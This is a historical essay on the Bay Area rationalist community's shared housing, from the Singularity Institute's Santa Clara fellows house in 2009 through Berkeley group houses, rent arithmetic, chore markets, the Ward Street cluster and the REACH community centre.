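Some visitors may have left because the house did not suit them. Will Newsome, who was working for the institute, noticed that the house's residents were far more open with criticism than most communities. He considered this a large advantage, but warned that someone easily upset might not be comfortable there for long. Nearly all the surviving testimonials are warm, but they appear under a recruiting post, where such a person would have been unlikely to mention their discomfort.

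Some people took a different route from Blume's. One fellow wrote about starting the programme knowing nothing about the singularity, rationality or safe AI. Several of the people who recommended it in December 2009 had been summer interns in 2008, before LessWrong existed, and for them the decision to return the following year mattered more than any single conversation.

### Workshops and spare rooms

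For the summer of 2011, the institute replaced the loose fellowship with a much more demanding program. *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) offered ten weeks of lectures, meditation, games and exercises, six days a week, again with room, board and airfare covered. Applicants had to have read at least some of Yudkowsky's Sequences and to pass an interview over Skype. The Iowa statistician, whose year-and-a-half wait was nearly over, would now have to make a longer commitment.

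Readers liked the idea but were put off by the programme's length. One estimated that it would take 660 hours, which would earn $5,280 at California's minimum wage, and recommended starting with a week to find the problems. The same commenter added that a two-week version would suit people who had to use their holidays. Another would have been ecstatic to come for one or two weeks but could not give up a summer's pay and work experience. A third got excited and read the application form, then remembered that they were getting married in July. Some readers also worried about the military model, and one asked how far participants could opt out of exercises without being sent home.

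In April the institute announced a one-week "mini-camp", from 28 May to 4 June. The comments may or may not have prompted this, but the short format persisted and became CFAR's main business. Attending a workshop took less commitment than a fellowship. Nobody had to suspend a degree or leave a job, so people could meet those they would be joining before deciding whether to move.

The institute also became more selective in its recruiting. Salamon had invited lawyers and managers in 2009, but they were no longer the target by June 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, wrote *Reaching young math/compsci talent*. He argued that young people were more open to radical ideas, not yet entrenched in careers and better at inventing new mathematics. He considered Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction one of the best ways to reach them. He also planned a summer programme for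 high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability that would cost roughly $30,000 and include no classes on existential risk.

In a set of case studies, CFAR (2017) described several alumni who moved after attending its workshops. Patrick LaVictoire was deciding between an academic career and a job as a data scientist when he attended one in 2012. He reported that the workshop gave him ideas that helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley, and that it strengthened his ties to people around MIRI, which he joined in 2015. Benya Fallenstein had already worked with MIRI from the University of Vienna, but could not bring herself to leave her doctoral programme. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she talked the problem through with a CFAR staff member, worked out what felt so bad about leaving, and found that she could fix it. Her conversation was similar to Blume's, except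 that she was already convinced of the cause.

Stephanie Zolayvar, a software engineer at Google in Seattle who gave part of her income to charity, took longer. After a workshop in September 2014, she trained as a mentor and volunteered at several more. In mid-2015 she left Google and moved to the Bay Area to look for work on the problems themselves, which also let her live near the friends she had made. According to CFAR, meeting people who already did such work had led her to believe she could do it too. At least for Zolayvar, repeated contact with these people seems to have done more to overcome self-doubt than the paragraph of exhortation Salamon had written to address it.

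CFAR selected these stories to show its own influence, and they depend on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done. LaVictoire thought that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 to about 60 per cent, but he did not expect this estimate to be especially accurate. Workshops also did not always draw people to the Bay Area. Victoria Krakovna attended a forerunner of CFAR's workshops in 2011, moved to Boston that autumn for her doctorate and joined the rationalists she had met. In 2013 she and several others started a group house there, Citadel, modelled on houses they had seen in California and New York.

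Free trips continued for people whose skills the movement particularly wanted. In 2015 CFAR ran, and MIRI funded, a three-week training programme for prospective AI safety researchers. The next year CFAR covered the expenses of AI researchers at a week-long workshop. In *Bay Area I*, Aslanides (2016) described coming a week early to see San Francisco, Berkeley and Silicon Valley.

Readers without a research career could still come as somebody's guest. In 2012 Shannon Friedman, a counsellor in Berkeley, offered her spare room on LessWrong to rationalist women who were "agenty", the community's word for people who act on their own initiative. The organiser of a LessWrong group in Fort Collins, Colorado, accepted. After an introductory video call, she and a friend from her group came for four days, and another Berkeley resident gave up his studio so that she could sleep there. Friedman planned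 the visit around her guest's wish to meet interesting people. They met Muehlhauser and Julia Galef, and at a housewarming party in San Francisco they met many people with start-ups and research projects. By the time the visitor returned to Colorado, she had become friends and writing partners with the organiser of Berkeley's LessWrong meetup.

An introduction like this could achieve in four days what a stranger might not manage in months, but it required a host. The institute had advertised its house to every reader of LessWrong and asked the nervous ones to write anyway, while private households had no duty to be so open. *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, an account of a later attempt to provide a public meeting place, traces the newcomers' difficulty to the group houses, where much of the socialising happened and residents invited people they already knew and trusted.

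## From a house in Santa Clara to offices in Berkeley, 2009 to 2013

From the summer of 2009, the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows lived and worked together in a large house on Benton Street in Santa Clara. In November 2010 the institute gave up the house and began moving the programme to Berkeley. By the summer of 2013 it shared an ordinary office there with CFAR.

### Daily life on Benton Street

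Fifteen LessWrong readers spent the first summer in the house, and about ten people were eating there the following May. The best picture of how they lived is in Kaj Sotala's diary, written as xuenay, especially his interview with Mike Blume, who had been in the house for nearly a year. Blume found communal living surprisingly easy and preferred it to living alone, although people sometimes made a mess or left dishes unwashed. He found the shopping trips daunting, but he liked being able to feed ten people from one pot and leave dinner to somebody else on other nights. People talked at all hours, and someone in the house could usually point him in the right direction on any subject.

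Getting around Santa Clara, a spread-out suburb, was harder. When Blume arrived, the household had one car, with a manual gearbox, and only Anna Salamon could drive it. Blume remembered just one resident besides Salamon who had a licence. He got his first licence at 24 so that he could help with the driving. He thought that taking on jobs like this had made him stronger.

He had also taught himself enough to help run the house network. He set up a private copy of LessWrong where residents could discuss their projects, and a virtual private network so people working elsewhere could connect to it. By May 2010 he was handing these duties to Louie Helm, a volunteer who later found the institute's office in downtown Berkeley.

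Salamon's recruiting post of December 2009, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, did not mention the house's library. A former summer intern who was back as a volunteer wrote in the comments that the house had "an awesome library", and another reader immediately asked for the catalogue. Blume, signing himself "House Librarian", posted a spreadsheet that he was compiling by scanning the books' barcodes with his webcam. It listed the books and the Wii games, and gave the location of each book, including some on the living room floor.

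Readers who had never been to Santa Clara then found uses for the catalogue. One sorted it by location, and another copied it to LibraryThing, a website for listing book collections, without waiting for Blume's permission. A third had already bought a book after browsing the list. A fourth hoped the catalogue would reassure people who were hesitating to apply, because it showed what the volunteers were reading and thinking about.

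The house was also a meeting place for readers who lived nearby. On 11 September 2010 it hosted a party for Yudkowsky's 31st birthday, open to readers of both blogs. Yudkowsky lived elsewhere and had no part in the fellows programme. One fellow who stayed for two weeks that year doubted that Yudkowsky knew they were there.

Yudkowsky found a use for the fellows that spring, when he was trying to turn his blog posts into a book. Without the constant comments he had got as a blogger, he was writing very slowly. A commenter on *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, Salamon's call of May 2010, quoted Sotala's account of how he helped. Yudkowsky came to the house one Monday to see whether it would help to have people watch him write and respond. He got some writing done and asked Sotala to come to his home on Wednesday. With Sotala there, he wrote more words of the book than on any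 previous day. Sotala went again on Friday and agreed to two more days the following week, though he was not entirely sure why Yudkowsky had picked him. Few people with ordinary jobs could have spared that much time at such short notice.

### Working without a timetable

The fellows' work varied. In the first summer, the programmer from Sweden who later found a job in the Bay Area worked on the Singularity Summit's website and on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton. The programmer also read many papers and books, played games and took trips to San Francisco. That summer's projects also included The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors enter their own probabilities for various events and see what these imply about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. According to Timelines, the institute had begun the site in 2008 and announced a test version in December 2009.

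A fellow who came for a month in 2010 helped write a grant application to the US National Science Foundation and drafted a paper applying Goodhart's law to AI. The law, which comes from economics, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. For example, if a central bank saw that unemployment fell whenever inflation rose, and deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, the connection might disappear.

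Fellows on Benton Street were largely free to do what they wanted. Many had come from universities or jobs where other people set the deadlines, and some found the freedom difficult. In the xuenay interview, Sotala said that he and several others had had trouble adapting to the lack of structure, though he had come to prefer it. Blume had less to say about it because his work on Rolf Nelson's start-up gave him more of a routine, but he had always struggled with organisation and self-discipline, and he had spent much of the year working on both with help from Salamon and Nelson.

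In the spring of 2010 the programme began using a points system for choosing projects. Blume had not used it himself but thought it was "pretty nifty". As he understood it, fellows still picked their own projects, and the points gave them a rough guide to which would be most valuable. Sotala promised a separate entry about the system. The interview does not cover who set the points or whether anything depended on earning them, so it is unclear whether the system was a serious management tool or more of a game.

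Michael Vassar, the institute's president, compared the house to a university, and Blume agreed. In Blume's view, every strategy against existential risk delegated the problem to someone else. Yudkowsky wanted to delegate it to a machine smarter than people, and the alternative was a large, connected group of capable people who would keep working on the problem and find solutions nobody had thought of yet. Blume considered starting this community one of the programme's main purposes.

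The house resembled a university in its library and late-night conversations, but it offered little formal teaching. Blume wanted the programme to get better at helping people become more disciplined and productive. That autumn the institute asked LessWrong's readers for specialists who would volunteer to teach the fellows skills that rationalists tended to lack. The next summer it greatly expanded its teaching with the boot camp.

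The programme's research output disappointed even people who sympathised with the programme. A LessWrong commenter who later went through a list of planned papers thought the institute had fallen for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. It had expected the fellows programme to help skilled people make quick progress on the papers, but many appeared in some form only after great delays. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, from December 2011, Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were still unwritten. He said that the conceptual work was done but the institute lacked researchers who could write it up. This suggests that the residents had found it much easier to talk about ideas than to finish papers about them.

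The programme did better by Blume's own standard, the people it brought together. Helm became the institute's director of development in 2011. Luke Muehlhauser, who was living in Los Angeles, had assumed he was not special enough to apply, but Helm had persuaded him to get in touch. Muehlhauser arrived as an unpaid intern in April 2011, after the move to Berkeley, and was running the institute by November.

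### Tortuga

The South Bay had another shared home at Tortuga, Patri Friedman's planned community in Mountain View. Shannon Friedman hosted a party for LessWrong readers there on 26 February 2011, with small-group conversations planned. This gave readers in the South Bay a home to meet in again, three months after the institute had left the house on Benton Street. The following month, she and another member began hosting the weekly Thursday meetups.

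Because Tortuga was a home, its meetups were less open than those at the Berkeley Starbucks, where anyone could walk in. People who wanted to come on a Thursday had to request an invitation through an online group, and the hosts asked them to be ready to reveal something they were consistently irrational about. After discussing ideas together, everyone would mingle. One guest planned to come straight from work and offered a lift afterwards to anyone living around San Mateo, about halfway to San Francisco. These meetups suited people with jobs and cars, which few of the fellows on Benton Street had.

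The hosts also said it would be a bonus if guests brought food that suited the paleo diet, which imitates what people supposedly ate before farming and so excludes grains. The guest who was coming from work, who usually brought vegetable chow mein to such events, asked whether there would be anything for vegetarians. After hearing more about the diet, the guest doubted they could survive on it for 12 hours, and wondered whether the hosts assumed most people there followed it or hoped to convert them. The guest thought rationalists should at least be able to discuss snacks rationally. The host explained that it was a personal preference. Guests in a private home had to take some account of how the residents lived, which nobody would have had to explain at a restaurant.

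Tortuga's meetups show that the South Bay still had an active group of readers after the institute left. By 2012 one of them, Shannon Friedman, was living in Berkeley, where she offered her spare room to visiting rationalists.

### The farewell party and the months without a house

Jasen Murray ran the fellows programme in its later period. In *Bye Bye Benton*, posted to LessWrong in November 2010, he wrote that the institute was moving the programme to "a larger and more permanent location in Berkeley". Nothing was final yet, but November would be the last month on Benton Street either way. He invited readers to one last party on Saturday 13 November to meet the staff and the fellows.

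Four people commented on the notice. Two asked for lifts to the party, one from San Francisco and the other, Lucas Sloan, from Berkeley. Sloan announced the area's weekly meetups the following spring. A third commenter congratulated the institute on "successfully leaving" Santa Clara, as if it had wanted to leave for some time. The fourth asked which part of Berkeley the institute was moving to.

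A LessWrong reader who was going to be in San Francisco in January 2011 asked on the site where the house was and whether it welcomed random visitors. The reply was that the programme had temporary arrangements while it looked for somewhere more permanent, and that the reader should contact Murray. The institute's offices were four flats in downtown Berkeley when National Public Radio reported on it on 11 January. These may have been the temporary arrangements.

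The institute continued to hold social events during these months. On 22 February it hosted cocktails and a screening of Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, beating two human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The event was by invitation only, whereas the farewell party on Benton Street had been open to any reader.

The flats were still both homes and workplaces. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky they were considering upgrading their "living/working facilities". The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Murray and two researchers each received $1,500 a month on top of room and board, leaving about $10,500 for everything else. If Salamon's earlier estimate of about $1,000 a month per fellow, including travel, still held in Berkeley, this would have paid for around ten people. The household would then have been about as large as it was in Santa Clara when Blume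 was cooking for it.

Murray added in a comment on Karnofsky's notes that the programme in its existing form would end in March. The fellows spent its last weeks on questions such as how an AI should make decisions, how to model its friendliness, and what the lack of any sign of alien civilisations implies about humanity's chances of colonising the stars. The boot camp was to run from the first week of June until mid-August.

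By the time the boot camp began, the institute had a separate place to work. It was renting a commercial floor as well as a flat, according to the notice for Berkeley's June meetup. It may have wanted the floor because the boot camp's lectures, games and exercises needed more space than a flat had. Murray left at the end of the summer for a business opportunity connected to his interest in making people more effective, and no longer ran the household he had brought to Berkeley.

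### Addison Street

Muehlhauser also wanted to bring people together, but in a workplace. Asked in the Muehlhauser video what the institute would do with $10 million or $100 million, he said he would try to recruit the world's best mathematicians and AI researchers and bring them into one building, because many things moved faster that way than over the internet. The institute had nothing like that amount of money. In the first half of 2013, it and CFAR were sharing what MIRI called a "much-too-small office on the outskirts of Berkeley".

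At the end of June 2013 the two organisations took over the third floor of a building on Addison Street, half a block from the Downtown Berkeley BART station and two blocks from the University of California campus. MIRI gave Louie Helm, by then its deputy director, most of the credit for getting the office. It expected the location to make it easier to meet professors and students, and said the university ranked fifth in the world in mathematics and first in mathematical logic.

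Logic had become much more important to MIRI by this time. One of its main questions, as the staff had told Karnofsky two years earlier, was how to build something that could keep modifying its own source code while keeping its overall goal. To do this safely, a program would need some way to prove that its next version will still pursue the same goal, and what a formal system can prove about itself is a classic subject in mathematical logic. In April 2013, according to Timelines, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of safe AI. It was now paying for an office two blocks from a university, though it had not named any university it wanted to be near when it moved to Silicon Valley in 2005.

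The location may have helped MIRI meet mathematicians, but a ranking is weak evidence that it did. Professors two blocks away had no particular reason to take an interest in a small nonprofit without academic standing. At most, the office made a first meeting easier to arrange.

Sharing the floor with CFAR had more immediate benefits. Each organisation could use the other's space for short periods, such as during MIRI's week-long research workshops. MIRI held one from 8 to 14 July, barely a week after moving in, and another in September. The two could also share printers and other equipment, and MIRI thought both would gain from contact between the people around them. CFAR had been part of the institute until 2012, so the research and the rationality training stayed together in the new office, even though separate organisations now ran them.

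MIRI's new office was larger than the old one and much easier to reach, but MIRI ended its announcement by warning that it could not yet accommodate "drop in" visitors because its staff kept irregular hours. Anyone who wanted to visit had to get in touch first. In 2009, by contrast, Salamon had offered interested readers the guest room for up to a week.

### Why Berkeley

In its public announcements, the institute did not explain why it chose Berkeley in 2010 over San Francisco or another part of the South Bay. Murray said only that the new location would be larger and more permanent. MIRI gave its reasons for choosing Addison Street in 2013, but by then it had been in Berkeley for two and a half years and was choosing between buildings. Being near a campus was a reason to prefer downtown to the outskirts, but in 2010 it would also have been a reason to move closer to Stanford, which had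 hosted the first Singularity Summit and was on the same side of the bay as Benton Street.

The institute may have moved to Berkeley because readers already lived there, but the growth of the Berkeley meetup is as likely to be a result of the move as a cause of it. The meetup was still tiny in the summer of 2010 and was growing rapidly when the institute arrived. Some of the new members were probably fellows and staff, or people who came to meet them. Others may have discovered LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which began to appear in February 2010.

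Transport is a better explanation for leaving Santa Clara. The household there had started with one car and one driver, and people who wanted to come to its last party needed lifts. In downtown Berkeley, residents could walk to the shops and take BART to San Francisco. The institute also flew in many of its visitors, who would have arrived without a car. BART served San Francisco's airport too, so a new fellow could reach Berkeley without a lift.

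But San Francisco also has BART and would have been just as convenient for people without cars. The likely obstacle there was cost. In September 2013, the region's public broadcaster published an employee's account of why BitGym, a small start-up, had moved to Berkeley (KQED, 2013). The writer cited relatively low housing prices, "nerd-friendly amenities" and a reasonable commute from the rest of the East Bay and most of San Francisco. The writer calculated that an office in downtown Berkeley could draw on two-thirds as many software engineers as one in SoMa, the San Francisco district south of Market Street, but thought SoMa's larger pool would matter only to a company that expected to become the next Twitter.

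The institute had even less need of that pool than BitGym did, since it was not hiring engineers. It did need to house about ten people on a small budget, and lower prices would have made this easier in Berkeley than in San Francisco. Nobody at the institute gave this as a reason at the time, and BitGym's experience dates from three years later. Still, the household lived on donations, wanted a larger place, and consisted mostly of people who could not drive, so it had good reasons to leave Santa Clara and few to pay San Francisco rents. Those reasons apply almost as well to Oakland, so they could explain a move to the East Bay but not the choice of Berkeley in particular.

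## How rationalist group houses work

After the fellows programme ended in 2011, LessWrong readers who wanted to live together had to find a house, persuade a landlord and pay the rent themselves. By the end of the decade they were renting more than thirty houses, most of them in Berkeley. The residents also took over work that the Singularity Institute had done on Benton Street with donors' money, such as housing newcomers and giving readers a place to meet.

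### Finding a house

Most households rented. Someone who wanted to start a house in Auckland asked LessWrong about this in *Are our community grouphouses typically rented or owned*. People replied that residents were usually young and lived in expensive cities. Many stayed for a few months or a year, until they finished a degree, settled down with a partner or wanted more control over their living space, so it made little sense for them to buy a share of a building. One reader had toured houses with a friend, hoping to buy one together and rent out the spare rooms, but the friend took a job in another city before they had worked out the legal side of co-ownership.

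Other houses relied on one resident's money. *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe* (Alicorn, 2017), a proposal for a building that its residents would develop together, describes a four-bedroom house that Alicorn's spouse could pay for alone. The couple could therefore choose housemates for their company or help with childcare, whether or not the housemates had any money. The drawback is that such a housemate lives there at a friend's discretion.

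Renters in Berkeley had to move fast. *Tips for Starting Group Houses*, by the founder of a Berkeley house called Zendo, advises everyone in a group to fill in a standard rental application and get a credit report before looking at any houses. The founder called within an hour of getting a website alert about the house that became Zendo, then went straight to see the property manager. Another visitor offered a down payment on the spot, but the founder handed over a stack of completed paperwork and got the house, for $200 to $300 less per room than similar places nearby. The founder thanked Yudkowsky and Louie Helm, among others, for help with the search.

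The founder thought agreement within the group was even more important. If one person wants a pretty house and another a cheap one, each will block the other's choices, and the founder believed that most would-be communities fail because of unnoticed differences like this. Zendo's residents agreed in advance to pay for a housekeeper and a hot tub, and to keep a paleo kitchen. When the hot tub ran well over its estimate, the founder asked everyone for the most they would pay and finished it for less.

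### Choosing housemates

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, started a house called the Bailey in about 2015 by inviting a list of people she wanted to live with. Some experiments with algorithms for matching people followed. Her experiences of shared housing before she came to the Bay Area were mixed, but she loved rationalist houses because the community was full of people whose oddities were likely to suit hers. At the Bailey there was always someone to talk to, about anything from gossip to AI, and busy people often stopped to eat together.

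Larger houses had to look beyond their founders' friends. In an undated advert, someone signing as Elizabeth sought residents for a house of 16 people in eight bedrooms, five minutes' walk from Ashby BART station in Berkeley. The advert listed the household's interests, including existential risk and machine learning, and said it might soon get a pet slime mould for computational experiments. The house was probably Event Horizon, a well-known rationalist house, since both were above a café.

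### Dividing the rent and the chores

When rooms differ in size, splitting the rent equally is unfair to whoever gets the smallest. Milvia House in Berkeley used a spreadsheet to calculate each room's rent from its floor area and a share of the common space, and charged more for a room if two people slept in it. The household could then adjust the rents by hand, for instance to reward the person who collected the money or to let people bid for the best room. A former resident shared the spreadsheet in *Rationalist households*, a 2013 thread in which London readers planned their own house.

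Suppose five people rent a four-bedroom house for $4,200. They split half the rent equally for the common space, which comes to $420 each, and divide the other half among the bedrooms by size. If the bedrooms measure 100, 120, 140 and 240 square feet, each square foot costs $3.50. The person in the smallest room pays $350 for it, or $770 in all. A couple in the largest room pay $840 for it and $840 for their two shares of the common space. That comes to $840 each, less than the $910 paid by the person in the 140-square-foot room.

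Chores were harder to divide. An experienced sharer told the London readers that coordination becomes difficult above three people, though another reader thought a simple chore rota could work for up to 12. The sharer said that most disputes between otherwise civilised housemates are about cleanliness. One contributor had shared a bathroom with a friend and never noticed that it was dirty, because the friend always lost patience first and cleaned it. The sharer recommended hiring a cleaner, holding a monthly meeting and writing down every agreement with a date for renegotiating it. The sharer argued that people expect friendship to make everyone cooperate, and that rules take that burden off the friendship. Some of the sharer's best domestic arrangements had been with near strangers, which is awkward for people who want to live together because they are friends.

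Some households tried markets. Grace mentioned that the Bailey had an internal currency, which she called confusing and did not explain. In a better-documented case, two LessWrong readers wrote software to auction chores in their house of seven. Residents bid the number of points they wanted for a job, and the household taxed everyone to pay the winner. If someone offered to clean the bathroom for 14 points and all seven paid equally, each would lose two points and the cleaner would come out 12 ahead. A resident who went into debt had to start bidding.

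A sceptic expected people to game the system once a price replaced the sense of obligation. One of the developers answered that it had worked for about six months, and that the market set who would do a chore and for how much, but residents still used social pressure to make sure it was done. *Cybernetic Governance in a Coliving House* (Kronovet, 2025) describes a similar system in a nine-bedroom house outside the rationalist community. Residents owed about two to four hours of chores and one 90-minute meeting a month, and the house survived turnover and quarrels. Kronovet co-owned the house and helped develop the software, so this is also a developer's account.

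### What a room cost

The best evidence on rents comes from Ward Street in Berkeley, where residents were recruiting neighbours in July 2017. A notice reproduced on the Alignment Forum offered a three-bedroom house there for $4,100 a month, or about $1,367 a room. Two weeks later, *Classified Thread 2* (2017), a page of adverts on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, listed prices for three more houses in the area. In a 2020 discussion of whether rationalists should move to Berlin, a commenter estimated that housing in a Berkeley group house cost about $12,000 a year.

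| Housing | Monthly rent | Per bedroom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bedrooms on Ward Street, 2017 | $4,100 | $1,367 | Alignment Forum |
| Five bedrooms by the Ward Street houses, 2017 | About $5,500 | $1,100 | *Classified Thread 2* |
| Four bedrooms by the Ward Street houses, 2017 | About $4,200 | $1,050 | *Classified Thread 2* |
| Three bedrooms a few blocks away, 2017 | About $3,100 | $1,033 | *Classified Thread 2* |
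| Place in a Berkeley group house, 2020 | | About $1,000 | Comment on moving to Berlin |
| Room in a 16-person house, undated | | $500 to $1,600, plus about $150 for expenses | Elizabeth |

The 2020 commenter was arguing that frugal people would save little on rent by leaving, and so had reason to quote a low figure. But three of the four houses advertised in 2017 cost only slightly more per room than that figure. The fourth, at $4,100 a month, cost each resident $16,400 a year.

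The adverts do not give the price of living alone in a flat. If a small flat cost $2,000 a month, for example, someone who chose the $1,367 room instead would have saved about $7,600 a year, and someone who chose the $1,000 room would have saved $12,000. One reader of the Ward Street notice thought that splitting the five-bedroom house looked like a better deal than room and board at the University of California, but the university's price included meals, and the reader wasn't sure how many months it covered.

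Rents for late 2026 are higher, at least at the top of the market. SabbaticalHomes lists a furnished three-bedroom house, *Very Special Architect designed Berkeley Hills Home*, at $6,000 a month from October to December, or $2,000 a bedroom. The monthly rent is 46 per cent more than that of the $4,100 house in 2017. An ordinary group house should cost less, because the Berkeley Hills house has a hot tub and a view of the Golden Gate Bridge, while the 2017 adverts described some of the Ward Street houses as old and not especially well maintained.

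### Guests and living rooms

High turnover sometimes left rooms empty, and households often let them to people new to the area. Elizabeth's house offered both short and long stays. *Rooms available in downtown Berkeley group house* advertised a six-bedroom house ten minutes' walk from the university. Its residents included people working at OpenAI and at CHAI, the university's centre for research on safe AI. Summer interns were staying temporarily, and the house could take other short-term visitors from June.

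The houses also served as meeting places. Elizabeth's household held potluck dinners, study groups and accountability clubs, whose members help one another keep to their goals. *Classified Thread 2* called the group houses "nuclei for social events and cooperation". According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, someone registered a website for the Rationalist House Games in May 2017. The games were a series of contests between houses, apparently run by CFAR.

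This hospitality cost the organisations very little because residents were already paying for the space. However, the residents chose the guests, which was a drawback for newcomers.

### How many people lived this way

*Location Discussion Takeaways*, which a MIRI employee wrote in late 2020 during a debate about leaving Berkeley, estimates the size of the community from its group houses. It counts about 30 houses in Berkeley and about 8 in San Francisco before the pandemic, which housed 190 people at an average of five each. It assumes that half the community lived in such houses, for a total of 380, but gives the figure as "at least 400" because 380 seemed low to the writer.

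The total rises in proportion to the number of houses and the number of people in each, and falls as the assumed share of the community living in the houses increases.

| Assumption changed | Houses | People per house | Share in group houses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 5 | 50% | 380 |
| Berkeley only | 30 | 5 | 50% | 300 |
| Smaller households | 38 | 4 | 50% | 304 |
| Larger households | 38 | 6 | 50% | 456 |
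| More people living elsewhere | 38 | 5 | 40% | 475 |
| Fewer people living elsewhere | 38 | 5 | 60% | 317 |
| Both assumptions low | 38 | 4 | 60% | 253 |
| Both assumptions high | 38 | 6 | 40% | 570 |

The share is the weakest of the three numbers, because someone who knows the community can list its houses but is more likely to overlook people who live alone or with a partner. Household size is also uncertain. Another Bay Area rationalist described the typical house as three to five people in their twenties or early thirties. That suggests an average of four, although a few houses as big as Elizabeth's would bring it back up. The count lists no houses in Oakland or the South Bay, where some rationalists also lived.

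The author thought the estimate was low mainly because the community had sold nearly 300 tickets for its Winter Solstice gathering in 2019. If all the buyers lived locally, 79 per cent of a community of 380 attended, which would be a remarkable turnout. But people travel to such gatherings and bring friends. If a quarter of the tickets went to outsiders, about 225 locals attended, or 59 per cent of 380. The ticket sales therefore make a total of 253 unlikely, but they don't show that the true number was above 400. Open parties and meetups usually drew about 150 people, and not the same ones each time. A total between 300 and 500 fits all of this, as well as the "few hundred" people mentioned in the Ward Street notice of 2017.

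### Ward Street

By July 2017 four rationalist houses, including the Bailey, stood close together on Ward Street. Their residents decided to turn the area into a centre for the community. They had first refusal on four more houses, three of them next door to the existing ones. All four belonged to one landlord, whom the residents had found reasonable to deal with. The new houses had 19 or 20 bedrooms in total. With one person in each of those rooms and five people in each original house, about 40 rationalists would have lived within a few blocks, a tenth of the estimated total for the Bay Area.

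Grace, who handled the enquiries, hoped for something like a student dormitory for adults. Ideally, private homes would surround a central place where people could go for company. Neighbours could share services, with one person mowing everyone's lawn, and use one good washing machine instead of five bad ones.

The notice invited any reader who liked the idea to apply, much as Anna Salamon had done for the house in Santa Clara eight years earlier, except that these applicants would have to pay rent. It also warned that some people had found the community life-changing, while others had found it disappointing and hard to get into. Living next door might help, but the organisers didn't promise that it would.

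### The plan for a Baugruppe

Alicorn wanted something more permanent than a street where rationalists happened to rent, because nobody friendly to the community controls the houses there and a few departures can break up the group. Alicorn proposed a Baugruppe (German for a group that develops a building together), in which each household would have its own unit and share other space with its neighbours. Alicorn thought there was enough demand for two buildings of ten to twenty adults each, one in the East Bay and one in the South Bay.

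The house on Benton Street partly inspired the new building. Alicorn remembered twenty rationalists living there together, with several cars that anyone could more or less borrow, and considered it a proof of concept. The new building would need fewer bunk beds, though, and rents that suited both a Google engineer and someone living on small online donations. It would also need a way to expel dangerous people without making residents consult a dozen neighbours before letting a brother sleep on the couch.

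Dozens of readers replied that they were interested, many with conditions such as putting the building in Canada, Australia or Appalachia, or waiting a few years. One commenter, citing a handbook for founders of intentional communities, warned that most people change their minds when they have to put down large amounts of money.

Another commenter, who had once tried to build this kind of housing, explained the legal and financial problems. If the group sold the units as condominiums, the Fair Housing Act, a 1960s anti-discrimination law, would stop it from choosing the buyers. If residents bought shares in a co-operative that owned the building, they would struggle to get loans, because few American banks outside New York lend for this purpose. A rich benefactor could buy the building and rent it out, but the residents would lose the financial benefits of ownership, and choosing the tenants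 might still be illegal.

Other readers objected, correctly, that the Act protects particular groups and that non-rationalists are not one of them. But it does protect religion and families with children, so a building that chose its residents by their beliefs, or by how they felt about young children, could easily break the law. Sharing a single house is legally much simpler, since people may generally choose whom they live with.

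Money was probably the greater obstacle. A reader who had studied prices found that larger buildings cost less per bedroom, but few people would put a large part of their income into one. The reader thought eight separate investors would be too many for an eight-unit building, because someone's circumstances would always change, and suggested that three stable households take on the risk and rent out the other units. No Baugruppe of the kind Alicorn described seems to have formed.

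Rationalists took over at least one building, Godric's Hollow, without any of this. Named after a village in the Harry Potter books, it had four units, and rationalists moved into them one by one as they became free. It helped that the landlord knew some of them and was a fan of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A commenter added that most landlords like to let to friends of good tenants, because they tend to be reliable and stay longer. Tenants could build a cluster this way with no capital, but they could lose it if the landlord sold.

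### Children

Alicorn's proposal for separate units around shared space was largely about children. A housemate can hold a baby while a parent goes to the bathroom, but a parent wouldn't ask a friend to drive ten minutes to do that. Alicorn's household had four bedrooms, though, and giving three children their own rooms would leave no space for housemates. Some people Alicorn liked living near also did not want to share a home with a small child. Separate units would solve both problems, and older children could move into their own unit for a "permanent sleepover" with friends.

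A rationalist parent described in the comments how friendships had faded after the children arrived. Only some of the friends who said they would stick around did. After parents turned down a dozen invitations, the invitations stopped and the parents were cut off. This parent was free at half past five or at nine, but not at eight, and loved having visitors after the children's bedtime. Someone from another community had seen seven or eight couples and some single people keep up a monthly gathering by letting the children stay up late or fall asleep on the couch. Each parent had less work as more children came.

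One commenter argued that group living raises the risk of child sexual abuse because families trust more adults with their children, and claimed that a quarter of children are abused. Another reader traced that figure to an unsourced information packet and pointed out that some definitions of abuse include accidentally seeing pornography. The exact rate matters less here than a third reader's warning that, in a close community, everyone may assume someone else has vouched for a person nobody really knows.

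One couple in the discussion bought a six-bedroom house already divided into two flats, lived in two of the bedrooms and let the rest to housemates, none of whom would have wanted to buy. They later added two bedrooms as the household grew. If they ever tired of housemates, they could keep one flat and let the other to strangers.

### REACH

The largest experiment of these years was a community centre. In December 2017 Sarah Spikes, a programmer who had lived in Berkeley group houses since 2015, began thinking about a place where newcomers could meet people without being invited to someone's home. She was the contact for people moving to the area, and she offered to meet them so that she could vouch for them at private events. They rarely accepted, and she usually didn't hear from them again.

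Spikes first wanted to buy a disused church, but in March 2018 she instead rented the four-bedroom ground floor of Event Horizon and called it REACH, short for the Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub. The floor had been a café where rationalists held regular meetups and, before that, an office of MIRI and CFAR, quite possibly the cramped one they left for Addison Street in 2013. It was easier to enter than CFAR's newer office, where Spikes had held her first few meetings and visitors had to get past a gate, a door and a lift, any of which might be locked.

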